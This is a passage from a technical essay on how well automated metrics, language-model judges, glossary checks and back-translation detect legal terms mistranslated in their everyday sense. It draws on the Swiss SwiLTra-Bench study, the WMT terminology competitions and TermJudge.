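Similarly, Sin, Xuan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Solving the Unsolvable* that automated metrics usually treat specialised legal terms "as normal words". They had used GPT-3.5 to translate one judgment of Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal in several ways and scored the results with xCOMET and UniTE, another trained metric. Some of the methods improved the translation according to one metric but not the other. A plain GPT-3.5 translation scored 0.22 on xCOMET and 0.62 on UniTE. Sin and colleagues offered the metrics' treatment of legal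 terms as an explanation for such results, but they didn't test it by changing a legal term and measuring the score.

### How language-model judges mark errors

A language-model judge needs no special training. GEMBA-MQM, which Tom Kocmi and Christian Federmann introduced in 2023, gives GPT-4 a source text and its translation, along with three worked examples. GPT-4 lists every error it finds with a category and a severity, as a human MQM annotator would. A program then turns the severities into penalty points. If GPT-4 lists no errors, the translation gets a perfect score.

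The result therefore depends on whether the model recognises the legal sense, and a segment as short as "Leave granted." may be as difficult for it as for the translation system. A model that judges its own translation is likely to interpret the phrase the same way in both tasks. A judge that finds the error must also assign it a severity.

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that large language models performed strongly at comparing whole systems, but that established reference-based metrics did better on single segments. Marking the exact errors in a translation remained difficult, especially finding most of them without false alarms. These weaknesses matter for legal terms because a wrong term is an error in one segment and may not affect a system's rank.

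The languages of many courts add another difficulty. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys 33 papers that used language-model judges in several languages or in languages with little training text. It finds inconsistent results, too much trust in the judges and widespread reliance on a single judge. It places only one of the 33 papers in its category for combining several judges, and that paper is about Swiss law.

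### The Swiss test

*SwiLTra-Bench* (Niklaus, Merane and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 180,000 pairs of translated passages from Swiss laws, headnotes (official summaries of leading Federal Supreme Court decisions) and the court's press releases. The main languages are German, French and Italian, with some laws in Romansh and English. Niklaus and colleagues ran many translation systems on this material and had lawyers rate a sample of the output, which also let them test the metrics.

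The lawyers were co-authors of the study. All had at least a bachelor's degree in Swiss law, and most were doctoral candidates. They rated translations of laws and headnotes by four systems: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1, Google's translation model MADLAD-400-7B, and a version of the open model Qwen2.5-32B that the team had fine-tuned on the Swiss data. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are several generations behind the strongest ones of late 2026.

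Each translation started with 10 points, and the results are reported on a scale of 100. A translation lost one point for a relevant legal term translated in an unusual but correct way, two for a wrong or missing term, and four for a critical error. In one example of a critical error from the guidelines, the translation cited the Swiss stock exchange act where the source cited the patent act. Style didn't count, and a repeated wrong term led to only one deduction.

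This scheme gives more weight to legal terms than most do, but the total score still doesn't identify the error, because a translation with one wrong legal term scores 80 and so does one with two unusual but correct terms.

Two lawyers independently scored each translation. Niklaus and colleagues measured the lawyers' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It was 0.56 for laws and 0.41 for headnotes, and researchers often want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. The two scores were identical in almost half of cases and less than 30 points apart in 92%. Niklaus and colleagues think headnotes produced more disagreement because they are longer and leave more to interpretation.

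The sample size is unclear. The study mentions 200 translations with two scores each in one place and 400 samples in another. The team removed 32 of the 400 because the lawyers' scores differed by 30 points or more. The 400 could be the 200 translations counted once per lawyer, but the confidence intervals are about as narrow as 368 separate translations would produce. Unless the analysis counted every translation twice, 400 translations is more likely, perhaps 200 passages from laws and 200 from headnotes.

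Niklaus and colleagues then built their own judge, SwiLTra-Judge. It receives the source, the official translation and the machine translation, and it deducts points under nearly the same rules the lawyers used. They tried 24 combinations of model, prompt and worked examples, and the final version averages the scores of two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The table shows how well its scores and those of other metrics correlated with the lawyers' average scores.

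| | Rank correlation with lawyers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SwiLTra-Judge, combined | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| SwiLTra-Judge, best single model | 0.50 | 0.42 to 0.59 |
| xCOMET | 0.48 | 0.40 to 0.57 |
| BLEURT (an older trained metric) | 0.36 | 0.26 to 0.45 |
| GEMBA-MQM, run by GPT-4o | 0.29 | 0.19 to 0.38 |
| BERTScore | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.27 |
| METEOR | 0.16 | 0.06 to 0.26 |

Niklaus and colleagues call the judge's lead over xCOMET statistically significant, but they calculated the p-value by treating the variation between subsets of the data as if it came from 368 separate correlations, which makes small differences look far too certain. The intervals overlap heavily, so the top three could easily rank differently in another sample. xCOMET's scores were also closer to the lawyers' in absolute terms, differing by 10 points on average, compared with 13 for the combined judge.

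The top correlations are better than they may look, because the lawyers didn't agree closely with each other and no metric can perfectly predict the average of such noisy scores. The gap between the top group and BERTScore or METEOR is too large to be chance. But the judge had advantages over GEMBA-MQM, because its instructions resembled the lawyers' own and it was given the official translation, while GEMBA-MQM normally works without a reference. Prompts that used the lawyers' deduction rules averaged 0.42, compared with 0.33 and 0.32 for two more general prompts.

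Larger models weren't better judges. Gemini 1.5 Flash reached a correlation of 0.50 in its best set-up, while the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro reached about 0.30. OpenAI's o1 models had very low or negative correlations, so Niklaus and colleagues left them out. Current models probably recognise more legal senses than any of these did, but a team using one as a judge would still have to check its judgments against those of lawyers.

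Removing the 32 cases of strong disagreement was meant to reduce noise, but it also removes cases in which a trained reader missed a serious error. If one lawyer deducted 40 points for a critical error and the other missed it, their scores would differ by 40 points and the case would drop out of the sample. Such cases would be the most informative for testing whether a metric can catch what people miss.

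The metrics can also disagree with the lawyers about which system is best:

| Average score | Laws: lawyers | Laws: xCOMET | Laws: GEMBA-MQM | Headnotes: lawyers | Headnotes: xCOMET | Headnotes: GEMBA-MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.6 | 93.3 | 88.9 | 89.2 | 90.9 | 86.5 |
| o1 | 89.9 | 92.3 | 93.0 | 84.3 | 89.6 | 92.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, further trained | 85.7 | 88.0 | 81.8 | 84.9 | 88.6 | 75.9 |
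| MADLAD-400-7B | 83.8 | 89.4 | 88.6 | 71.8 | 85.6 | 76.1 |

The lawyers rated Claude highest for both laws and headnotes, and so did xCOMET. GEMBA-MQM rated o1 highest, possibly because it used GPT-4o, which has the same developer as o1. On laws, it also rated MADLAD almost level with Claude, while the lawyers put Claude 11 points ahead. xCOMET's ranking nearly matched the lawyers' but understated the differences. On headnotes, Claude led MADLAD by 17 points according to the lawyers and by five according to xCOMET.

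### Ratings from one field, texts from another

Trained metrics may do worse on kinds of text missing from their training data. Zouhar and colleagues tested this with medical abstracts. They collected about 25,000 human annotations of translations by 21 systems in 11 translation directions, and measured each metric's improvement over the average of BLEU, chrF and TER. Trained metrics such as COMET were far ahead of these simple scores on WMT's usual texts, but their lead was much smaller on the medical texts and in some cases disappeared. BERTScore, which doesn't learn from human ratings, showed no such drop.

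Further experiments traced the problem to the human ratings used to train COMET. Improving the underlying language model on medical text helped BERTScore but not COMET. Training COMET on medical ratings did help. Its correlation with the annotators, measured on a stricter scale than Spearman's, rose from 0.287 to 0.313 with 1,000 medical ratings and to 0.328 with 6,000. Even without this training, COMET was still the best metric for medical text. The drop is therefore a reason to expect less from a trained metric on unfamiliar text, but not to go back to BLEU.

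Later evidence is broadly consistent with this. In the Swiss test, xCOMET did much better than BERTScore and METEOR on legal text, but Niklaus and colleagues didn't also run it on general text, so the test doesn't show how much worse it does on legal text. Alastruey and colleagues found a clearer effect of language. For translation between languages with plenty of training data, xCOMET's best correlation was 0.60 and chrF++'s was 0.42. Between languages with less data, both were about 0.39. An Indian court that translates into a smaller language would therefore face both an unfamiliar kind of text and an unfamiliar language.

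Collecting legal ratings could help, as the medical ratings did. The Swiss lawyers produced at most a few hundred, fewer than the 1,000 that first improved COMET on medical text. More ratings would still do little to improve a metric's handling of semi-technical terms unless the texts contained enough errors in those terms and the raters knew enough law to mark them.

### What a correlation leaves out

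A correlation of 0.5 with lawyers' scores doesn't mean that a metric catches about half of the serious errors, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose lawyers have scored a large set of translated segments out of 100. Ordinary differences in quality give the scores a standard deviation of 15 points. Another 2% of the segments contain an everyday-sense error that lowers the score by 20 points, as in the Swiss scheme, and these errors are unrelated to the other differences.

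The variance from ordinary differences is 15², or 225. The everyday-sense error adds

$$0.02 \times 0.98 \times 20^2 = 7.84$$

which is only about 3% of the total. A metric that measured ordinary quality perfectly but never noticed the error would have a correlation of $\sqrt{225/232.84}$, or 0.98. A program that ignored everything else and flagged every such error would have a correlation of $\sqrt{7.84/232.84}$, or 0.18.

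| Segments with the error | Perfect on quality, blind to the error | Detects only the error, every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.93 | 0.37 |

The perfect detector would do about as well as BERTScore did in the Swiss test, and an evaluator who chose between metrics by correlation would discard it. Even if the penalty were raised to 60 points and the error affected 2% of segments, the blind metric would still reach a correlation of 0.87.

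The choice of systems in a test also affects which metric looks best. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, explain that human rankings depend mostly on whatever varies most between the systems. If all the systems keep the meaning equally well but some write more smoothly, the ranking will follow fluency, and so will the metrics that agree with it. They express the balance as

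$$\beta = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_f^2}$$

where $\sigma_a^2$ is the variance of the systems' penalties for errors of meaning and $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of their penalties for errors of fluency. With variances of 1 and 4, for instance, β is 0.2, and the test mostly rewards metrics for noticing fluency.

Recent WMT data lean the other way, towards meaning, but the balance varies considerably by language pair and year. Shayegh and Kazemi propose giving the systems different weights so that evaluators can set β themselves, which they consider especially important in sensitive fields. A high β would be sensible for law, but it would favour metrics that respond to meaning in general, and a legal term is a small part of that meaning too.

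Breaking down an average score can help show where a system is weak. On the Mizo court data, *Towards English–Mizo Legal Machine Translation* reports a BLEU score of 34 for segments with abbreviations but only 20 for those with legal terms. WMT (2025) warns that a fluent but seriously misleading translation can be "hidden in the average" of a general test. It invites researchers to submit test suites, which are collections of sentences that target one problem.

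### Planting errors to test the metrics

A challenge set tests a metric by pairing a correct translation with one that contains a deliberate error. The metric passes if it scores the correct one higher. The best-known example, ACES (2022), covers 68 kinds of error in 146 language pairs. These include ambiguous words translated in the wrong sense, but ACES tests general language, not legal terms.

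A newer dataset, *LexFlip* (Baral, 2026), does test legal meaning, but in simplified French rather than in translation. It takes sentences from two Quebec statutes, on car insurance and road safety, and makes one small change to each that reverses or alters its legal effect. Some changes replace "doit" (must) with "peut" (may), and others swap the insurer with the insured or multiply an amount by ten. The 373 altered sentences keep on average about 93% of the original words and still read like statutes.

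Passing such a test can mean very little. The BERTScore variants all gave the original sentence a higher score than the altered one, every time, but by a tiny amount. Baral therefore measures how much of its own range a metric uses. If $m(s,s)$ is the score of a sentence compared with itself, $m(s,s')$ its score against the altered version and $m(s,u)$ its score against an unrelated sentence, then

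$$\text{margin} = \frac{m(s,s) - m(s,s')}{m(s,s) - m(s,u)}$$

A margin of 1 means the metric scores the altered sentence the same as an unrelated one, and 0 means the change doesn't affect the score.

| | Identical sentence | Altered legal effect | Unrelated sentence | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference model, both directions | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Language-model judge | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
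| Share of words in common | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| BERTScore (one French version) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

The inference model estimates whether one sentence follows from another, and Baral ran it in both directions. A sentence that says a driver "may" do something doesn't follow from one that says he "must not". The inference model was the only kind of metric that reacted strongly to the altered sentences. The judge, a DeepSeek model, gave them an average of 6.69 out of 10, which many people would take as a pass.

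The judge's instructions were partly responsible. They required a one-point deduction for each legal error, so a single reversal of the law could lower the score only slightly. With a bare instruction that left out the list of error types, the judge's margin rose from 0.42 to 0.69. In the Swiss results, however, detailed deduction rules brought the judge closer to the lawyers. Rules that improve agreement on overall quality may also limit how heavily a judge can penalize one decisive error.

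It also scored opposite changes differently, giving an average of 4.72 when "must" became "may" and 8.02 when "may" became "must." Both changes alter the law's meaning. A citizen who reads "must" where the statute says "may" could believe she has a duty that doesn't exist.

Baral also ran the metrics on 297 insurance clauses that GPT-4 Turbo had simplified and five law students had rated for legal meaning. The difference in length between the original and the simplified version correlated with the ratings at 0.64, better than any of the embedding metrics or the inference model. Only the judge did better, at 0.76. The average student's ratings correlated with those of the other four at 0.60. Length works because the students deducted points for omissions, which shorten the text. On the altered statutes, the margin for length was 0.01.

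These results may not carry over to translation. Baral didn't include harmless rewordings, so a metric whose score changes sharply after any edit would also do well. The inference model may have done well because its training data contain many sentences with "not", "all" and "some" exchanged. That training wouldn't help it with "leave granted", where the difficulty is the second meaning of "leave". A judge that answers a question about one term at a time, as in *TermJudge* (2026), avoids the averaging but still needs knowledge of such meanings.

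Baral concludes that a metric that can't distinguish "must" from "may" shouldn't be used to decide whether a clause is safe to publish. He recommends using such scores to choose which clauses a person should check first. Quality estimation is doubtful even for that purpose when a legal term has been translated in its everyday sense, because a fluent translation that matches the ordinary meaning of the source is likely to rank near the bottom of the list.

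## Can a check against a glossary catch the error?

BLEU, COMET and most language-model judges score a whole sentence or document, so one wrong legal term can barely change the score. A glossary check tests only the terms. An evaluator lists source terms with their prescribed translations, and a program searches the machine's output for those translations. If the list pairs "leave" with "anumati" (permission), a translation that begins "chutti swikriti" (time off approved) fails the check. The method suits terms with one meaning and one translation, but a semi-technical legal term often has several meanings and several translations.

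### Counting the listed translations

A term occurrence is one appearance of a term in the source text, paired with the words that translate it. The term success rate is the share of occurrences that have a listed translation:

$$\text{term success rate} = \frac{\text{occurrences translated with a listed form}}{\text{all occurrences of listed terms}}$$

Many programs don't pair each source term with its translation. In *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a translation model from the AI company Cohere, a term counts as a success if it occurs in the source and the prescribed form occurs anywhere in the translation. Carraro and colleagues also accepted listed synonyms when they tested their Nheengatu system on the Brazilian Constitution. They fixed the list before the terminology experiments, so they couldn't adjust it to suit the results. But the list included the glossary they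 had trained the system on, so the score partly reflects how well the system learned that glossary. Their test set had 232 term occurrences, which gives a margin of error of about six percentage points for a success rate near 50%.

Term consistency measures whether a system translates a term the same way each time. The usual version needs no glossary. A program finds the most common translation of each term, calculates the share of the term's occurrences that use it, and averages these shares over all the terms.

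Suppose an English judgment uses "consideration" four times in its contract sense and "claimant" six times. The Spanish glossary lists "contraprestación" and "demandante". Three invented systems translate the judgment:

| | "consideration" (4) | "claimant" (6) | Term success | Consistency | Everyday-sense errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | contraprestación 2, nada a cambio 1, consideración 1 | demandante 5, parte actora 1 | 7/10 = 70% | 67% | 1 |
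| System B | consideración 4 | demandante 6 | 6/10 = 60% | 100% | 4 |
| System C | contraprestación 2, nada a cambio 2 | parte actora 6 | 2/10 = 20% | 75% | 0 |

"Parte actora" is an ordinary Spanish court term for the claimant, and "nada a cambio" (nothing in return) is a fair way to say there was no consideration. System C therefore made no mistakes, but it has by far the lowest success rate. System B wrote "consideración" (thoughtfulness) every time, so its consistency is perfect, as is that of GPT-4's Turkish for "trust loan".

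The check still has two advantages over BLEU. In a 5,000-word judgment with 200 term occurrences, one mistranslated "leave" lowers the success rate by half a percentage point, about 20 times its effect on the BLEU score. A program can also list the failures, so a bilingual lawyer can go straight to them. For the three systems above, she would look at 15 failures to find five errors.

### Correct translations that fail and wrong ones that pass

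System C's problem is common, because people who write about specialised subjects vary their terms. Dahan, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied this variation in English–French texts about language technology in *Improving Term Evaluation in Machine Translation*. Only about 62% of term occurrences matched the glossary exactly. Counting plurals and other inflections as matches raised this to between 82% and 87%, and the rest were shortened, reordered or otherwise altered. Human translators varied their wording more than the four machine systems did, so a consistency score tends to penalise normal human writing.

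Dahan and colleagues give "contract of employment" and "employment contract" as an example of variation in legal terms. The two differ only in word order, and no reader would mind if a translator switched between them. The researchers also treat "action for damages" and "claim for damages" as near-synonyms. In law that depends on the sentence, because an action is a lawsuit, while someone can send a claim to an insurer without going to court. A lawyer therefore has to decide which variants are harmless.

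Dahan and colleagues accept that consistency is necessary when a glossary prescribes a single form, for example to protect a trademark or ensure safety. Consistency is also necessary in contracts and statutes. In the narrative part of a judgment, however, switching between "demandante" and "parte actora" does no harm.

The opposite failure, in which the check marks an everyday-sense error as correct, matters more here. An English–Hindi glossary that covers all of Indian law needs to list both "anumati" (permission) and "chutti" (time off) under "leave", since employment law uses the word in the second sense. A program that accepts any listed form would pass "chutti swikriti" at the top of a Supreme Court judgment. Adding translations to an entry means that fewer correct translations fail, but it also lets errors through if an added translation belongs to another sense.

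The check can also go wrong when the source word has its everyday sense. If the glossary lists "contraprestación" for "consideration", the check requires that word in the translation of "after careful consideration of the evidence". A correct translation such as "tras examinar detenidamente las pruebas" fails, while the nonsensical "tras una cuidadosa contraprestación de las pruebas" passes. Instructing a translation system to use the same glossary may cause this error.

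Some errors pass because the program counts words across a whole document. In the 2025 competition described below, the organisers counted how often the listed translations of a source term appeared anywhere in the output, divided that by how often the source term appeared, and capped the result at 1. Suppose a system translates "consideration" correctly as "contraprestación" three times and wrongly as "consideración" once. If it also translates "remuneration" as "contraprestación" once, which is reasonable, the count is four out of four and the check misses the error. Pairing each occurrence with its own translation would prevent this.

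### What the WMT terminology competitions measured

WMT has run terminology competitions in 2021, 2023, 2025 and 2026. *Findings of the WMT25 Terminology Translation Task* (Semenov, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the 2025 edition, which used no legal texts. One track used single sentences from the software company SAP's documentation, translated from English into Spanish, German and Russian. The other used chapters of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's annual reports, in English and Chinese.

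Each system translated the material three times: with no dictionary, with a dictionary of the real terms, and with a dictionary of random words from the text. The random words serve as a control because any dictionary made from the reference translation reveals part of the answer, so comparing only against no dictionary would overstate the value of the terms. The table gives averages for three of the SAP systems. "Quality" is chrF++, the character-overlap score, and the other figures cover only the real terms.

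| | Quality: no dictionary | Quality: random words | Quality: real terms | Term success: random words | Term success: real terms | Consistency: real terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-term-guide (OpenAI's o3 with instructions about terms) | 63.6 | 68.1 | 71.0 | 49.2% | 99.1% | 87.7% |
| CommandAWMT (a Cohere model) | 60.7 | 63.7 | 65.9 | 45.8% | 79.9% | 86.6% |
| CurTermNLLB (a small adapted NLLB model) | 55.6 | 58.8 | 60.1 | 36.1% | 63.4% | 88.0% |

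For o3-term-guide, a dictionary of random words from the reference raised quality by 4.5 points and one of real terms raised it by 7.4, so more than half of the gain came from seeing part of the reference. The weaker systems gained about as much from random words as from real terms. The right entries had a much larger effect on the terms themselves. o3-term-guide produced the prescribed term about half the time without them and almost always with them.

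That 49.2% shouldn't be taken as a typical failure rate. SAP's dictionary gives the company's preferred terms, and a different word may also be correct. The organisers also chose segments in which an editor had corrected a machine translation's terminology, so these were terms that machines tended to get wrong. This is a good way to choose test items, and a legal version could use judgments in which a reviser had corrected a term translated in its everyday sense.

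Consistency scores hardly distinguished the systems. CurTermNLLB used the prescribed Russian term only 34.6% of the time, but it used other words consistently, so its Russian consistency score was 88.8%, close to o3-term-guide's 90.4%. When Semenov and colleagues measured consistency against the dictionary's translation instead of the system's most common one, the differences became clear, but this measure correlated at 0.96 with term success and so added little information.

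General quality scores were a poor guide to how well systems translated terms. Semenov and colleagues compared how the metrics ranked the systems, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The τ between BLEU and term success was 0.22, which isn't statistically significant. Their conclusion that a test of terminology needs at least one measure of its own is sound. But as far as they know, nobody has compared scores like these with human judgments of the terms.

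The document track was harder. Dictionaries had up to 1,000 entries, most of them irrelevant to the chapter being translated, and the best average success rate was 83.6%. One system reached 96.6% when translating into Chinese and 62.4% into English. The organisers also had language models mark errors in these translations, and GPT-4o sometimes marked a terminology error where the output matched the dictionary exactly.

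The success rate can depend heavily on which words the list contains, as an experiment by Liu, Qader and colleagues (2025) shows. In *Lingua Custodia's participation at the WMT 2025 Terminology shared task*, they gave small language models dictionaries of random words and of real terms, then counted exact matches. Random words matched far more often. Their summary gives ranges of 0.77 to 0.96 for random words and 0.40 to 0.55 for real terms. In their detailed results, the two models scored 0.71 to 0.82 and 0.40 to 0.56 before any further training, and random words reached 0.96 only after training that rewarded matches. Liu and colleagues explain that the random words usually have general meanings, so the models would probably have translated them as expected anyway.

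A legal glossary contains easy terms, such as "court" and "contract", as well as semi-technical terms, such as "consideration", whose legal meaning differs from their everyday one. Suppose a judgment has 200 term occurrences, of which ten are semi-technical. A system that translates the other 190 correctly but gets five of the ten wrong has a success rate of 97.5%, despite a 50% error rate on the terms that are likely to mislead the reader. Evaluators looking for everyday-sense errors therefore have to report results for semi-technical terms separately.

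Training a system to satisfy the check can also lower its estimated translation quality. Liu and colleagues rewarded two models for a combination of BLEU and the share of prescribed words that appeared in the output. One model's German success rate rose from 55% to 71%, but its score on CometKiwi, a quality-estimation metric, fell from 0.80 to 0.71. The other model's success rate rose nearly as much, with almost no drop in its CometKiwi score.

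The 2026 competition replaced the SAP sentences with documents from engineering, medicine and finance, to be translated from English into Polish, Spanish into Basque and Chinese into English (WMT, 2026). The introduction to WMT (2026) lists legal texts among those where machine translation is still "far from saturation", but the competition included none. A new metric assesses whether the prescribed terms fit the grammar of the sentence, which matters because Polish and Basque words change their endings.

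*SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (Liao and Melero, 2026) gives the official results for the best eight of 22 entries in the track that supplied a dictionary. The highest average term success was 95.7%, compared with 96.4% for the human reference translation. In Polish, the human translation scored 93.6%, and five of the eight systems beat it. Those five were not necessarily better than a professional at Polish terminology, because a higher score means only that they followed the dictionary more strictly.

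Part of the problem was that the dictionary gave "boot lid" and "trunk lid" the same Polish translation, so a system that followed it had to translate "both the boot lid and the trunk lid" as "both the boot lid and the boot lid". CometKiwi scored a version that varied the wording higher, but the term check penalised that version. English legal drafting often pairs near-synonyms like these. If a Spanish glossary lists "nulo" for both "null" and "void", following it strictly turns "null and void" into "nulo y nulo", where a lawyer would write "nulo y sin efecto".

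### Judging each departure from the list

*TermJudge*, a metric released in 2026, tries to separate errors from legitimate variation. It applies the glossary first and asks a language model only about the cases that the glossary doesn't settle. The procedure is as follows:

1. A program finds every occurrence of the glossary's concepts in the source document, including shortened and reordered forms. A language model copies out the words that translate each one.
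2. The metric chooses an expected translation for each source form. If the glossary has one, it uses that. If not, it takes the translation that the system used most often in the document, after the language model has checked that it isn't an error. If it is, the model writes a replacement.
3. An occurrence that matches the expected translation passes automatically. Source forms that occur only once in the document are an exception, and the language model always judges them.
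4. For each mismatch, the language model decides whether the translation is wrong. It sees the sentence, the preceding sentences, the glossary entry and the concept's other translations, and it chooses "no error" or one of 13 labels. One label is for a general-language word used instead of the term.
5. If the translation isn't wrong, the model decides whether the change of wording is justified, for instance because it avoids repetition or explains a term at its first mention.
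6. Each verdict has a penalty, and the document's score is the average penalty over all occurrences.

This metric would send system C's "parte actora" and "nada a cambio" to the language model, which could accept both. It would also send system B's "consideración", because the glossary lists "contraprestación". If the glossary had no entry for "consideration" in that form and the language model didn't reject "consideración", that would become the expected translation, because it is the system's most common one, and all four errors would pass.

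The main test of individual verdicts used ten geoscience articles that a single system had translated from English into French. Two annotators working together had labelled 1,019 of the 3,373 term occurrences as errors. For this test the researchers turned off the automatic pass for matches, so the language model, GPT-4.1 mini, judged every occurrence. It found 61% of the errors and accepted 85% of the correct translations. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two shares, was 0.728, where guessing would give 0.5. More than a third of the occurrences it flagged were correct.

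It did worse on some kinds of error than others, accepting 40 of 65 invented literal renderings. In one example, it described a literal French rendering of a geological term as established usage in the field, though annotators had marked the rendering as an invention. The same mistake is easy to make with legal phrases, because "executive action" for the Spanish "acción ejecutiva" (enforcement proceedings) also looks like a real term.

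The category closest to the everyday-sense error is a general word used instead of a term, and the sample had only 23 of these. The judge flagged 18 of them, or 78%, with a 95% interval of about 58% to 90%, and accepted the other five. It gave seven the right label, treated seven as unjustified changes of wording and gave four some other error label. The label itself is much less reliable. The judge used it 50 times, and the annotators agreed seven times. Of the other 43, 16 were correct translations. Counting the label would therefore give a poor estimate of how often the error occurs.

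A second test compared metric and human rankings of ten sets of translations of 50 biomedical documents, again from English into French. Eight sets came from machines and two from people. The human ranking counted MQM penalties only for errors that overlapped a term. The agreement score is based on whether the metric separates each pair of sets as confidently as the human scores do. A perfect score is 1, and chance gives about 0.59.

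| | Agreement with human scores | Without source forms that occur once |
|---|---|---|
| TermJudge | 0.844 | 0.750 |
| Quality estimation applied only to mismatched terms | 0.769 to 0.803 | 0.725 to 0.752 |
| Matching against the glossary or the document's usual translation | 0.723 to 0.730 | 0.770 to 0.778 |
| General quality estimation | 0.729 to 0.736 | 0.729 to 0.736 |

General quality estimation scores whole sentences, so its figures don't change in the last column. In the full test, simple matching against the glossary did no better than general quality estimation, and the judge did significantly better than both. But two of the three methods that applied quality estimation to mismatches were statistically tied with the judge, and when forms that appear only once were removed, no method differed significantly from it. Much of the judge's advantage seems to come from those forms, for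 which a document offers no other translation to compare.

The same work also tested including the glossary in a translation system's instructions. In talks about language technology, the share of terms with a wrong equivalent fell from 18.6% to 9.3%. CometKiwi, applied to whole sentences, still scored the version without the glossary higher in 11 of 16 comparisons. A court that chose its translation software by general quality estimation could therefore reject the version with better terms.

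### Would the judge work on legal texts?

TermJudge has been validated on science and medicine, in one language pair, with one small language model. A stronger current model would probably recognise more legal senses. Other difficulties come from TermJudge's design.

"Leave" in "leave granted" often occurs only once in a court judgment, so the language model would judge its translation even if it matched the glossary. This could catch the error, but on geoscience terms that occurred once, the model's verdict was right only 66% of the time, compared with 79% for the others. When a term occurs several times, the model doesn't judge translations that match the glossary. If the glossary lists "chutti" (time off) under "leave", every repeated "chutti" therefore passes.

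The program that finds the terms can also mistake an ordinary word for a technical one. In a manual check of texts about language technology, about 91% of the occurrences it found were genuine terms. The errors included the verb "split" and the word "Table" in a caption. Legal English has many more words that can be mistaken this way, such as "consideration" in "after careful consideration".

The penalties may also be in the wrong order for law. They come from a scheme for annotating specialised scientific translation, where a neighbouring term costs less than a general word. The table applies them to examples from earlier sections, with the labels that the judge would most plausibly choose:

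| Translation | Likely label | Penalty | Effect in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| "larceny" through a smashed car window as "hurto" | neighbouring concept | 1 | names the wrong Spanish crime |
| "limited partnership" as the Polish for a limited company | neighbouring concept | 1 | misstates who is liable for the debts |
| "without consideration" as "sin nada a cambio" | paraphrase, or no error | 1 or 0 | correct |
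| "without consideration" as "sin consideración" | general word | 3 | hides the reason for the decision |
| "consideration" kept in English and explained | left untranslated, or no error | 4 or 0 | correct |

Using the name of a related concept can be a worse error in law than in geology, because a lawyer may apply the wrong rule, while a geologist is at least in the right area and may be corrected by the rest of the article. The scheme may also penalise words kept in the source language too heavily. It reserves the penalty of 4 for terms that have an established equivalent, but a judge that wrongly treats "contraprestación" as such a term would penalise a careful translator who kept the word more than a careless one who mistranslated it.

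Changing the penalties is easy because the score depends only on the labels. The researchers recalculated their results under 4,096 sets of weights without querying the language model again. They varied the weights for grammar, word structure and similar errors but kept those for neighbouring concepts and general words fixed, so the results don't show how sensitive the rankings are to the order of these two, which matters most in law. New weights also can't correct a wrong label. The judge flagged 215 of 227 translations that had changed the content of a term, but labelled 126 of them as neighbouring concepts, which would lose them one point each.

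### Where a legal glossary comes from

All these methods need a list, and a good legal one is hard to get. Published dictionaries can contain the error that the check is supposed to find, as Biel's Polish examples showed. A program that used such a dictionary would mark the mistake as correct and a better translation as wrong.

Official lists may also be unusable because their terms are not paired across languages. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority publishes its glossary in English and in Chinese, but Semenov and colleagues could not use it because the two lists have different orders and different numbers of entries. Instead, they had GPT-4.1 extract pairs of terms from the bilingual annual reports, and two people reviewed the result. A court with certified translations of its past judgments could do the same, with lawyers as the reviewers.

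If a program builds the glossary, the text it draws on matters. Liu and colleagues trained their models with dictionaries extracted from translated text without human supervision. This method is quick, but a dictionary extracted from general web text will tend to list the most frequent translation of each word. For "leave", that is the everyday translation, so the glossary would have the same bias as the translation systems it was meant to test.

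Even large glossaries have gaps. The biomedical test of TermJudge began with 729 concepts that researchers found by reading the documents. MeSH, a standard medical vocabulary with 30,915 concepts in its bilingual version, contained only 15.2% of them in exactly the same form and 31.7% after allowing for variants. The researchers translated the remaining 68.3% themselves. IATE, the EU's term base, is much larger than MeSH, but it serves EU institutions and may not cover a national court's procedural phrases. A glossary check ignores any phrase that isn't on its list, so the success rate is the same whether that phrase is translated correctly or not.

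The dictionaries for the 2026 competition contain only pairs of source and target terms, so they can't record the jurisdiction, date or facts on which a legal translation can depend. TermJudge's format is a little better because it groups terms by concept, so "leave" as permission and "leave" as time off could be separate entries. But the program that finds the terms would still have to choose the right entry for each occurrence, which is the same choice the translation system got wrong.

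A list for finding everyday-sense errors can be much shorter than a full legal glossary, since it needs only the terms that systems tend to mistranslate. Liao and Melero describe a simple way to find candidates. To choose training data, they had their model translate medical text without a glossary and kept only the sentences where it missed at least one prescribed term, which removed nearly half of the data. In a controlled comparison, term success was 89.9% after training only on hard examples and 78.7% after training only on easy ones. A court could run its own software over old judgments in the same way, and a lawyer could then sort the mismatches into harmless variants, wrong legal terms and everyday meanings. The terms in the last group would form a short list to check in every new translation.

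## Do back-translation, comprehension questions and paired test sentences reveal the error?

A glossary check covers only the terms on its list, and someone who knows both languages has to write that list. A judge who reads English but not Hindi can check a Hindi translation without a glossary by having software translate it back into English. She can also compare answers to the same questions based on each text, or choose a system that has done well on a test of ambiguous words. These methods all test meaning more directly than a glossary does, but back-translation, the easiest of them, often hides errors in which a legal term is translated in its everyday sense.

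### How a wrong translation comes back right

The Hindi word "chutti" means time off, which English often calls "leave". If the software translates "chutti swikriti" back as "leave granted" or "leave approved", the judge sees her own words, or nearly, and has no reason to suspect that the Hindi is about a holiday. English uses "leave" for both permission and time off, so back-translation merges two meanings that Hindi has separate words for.

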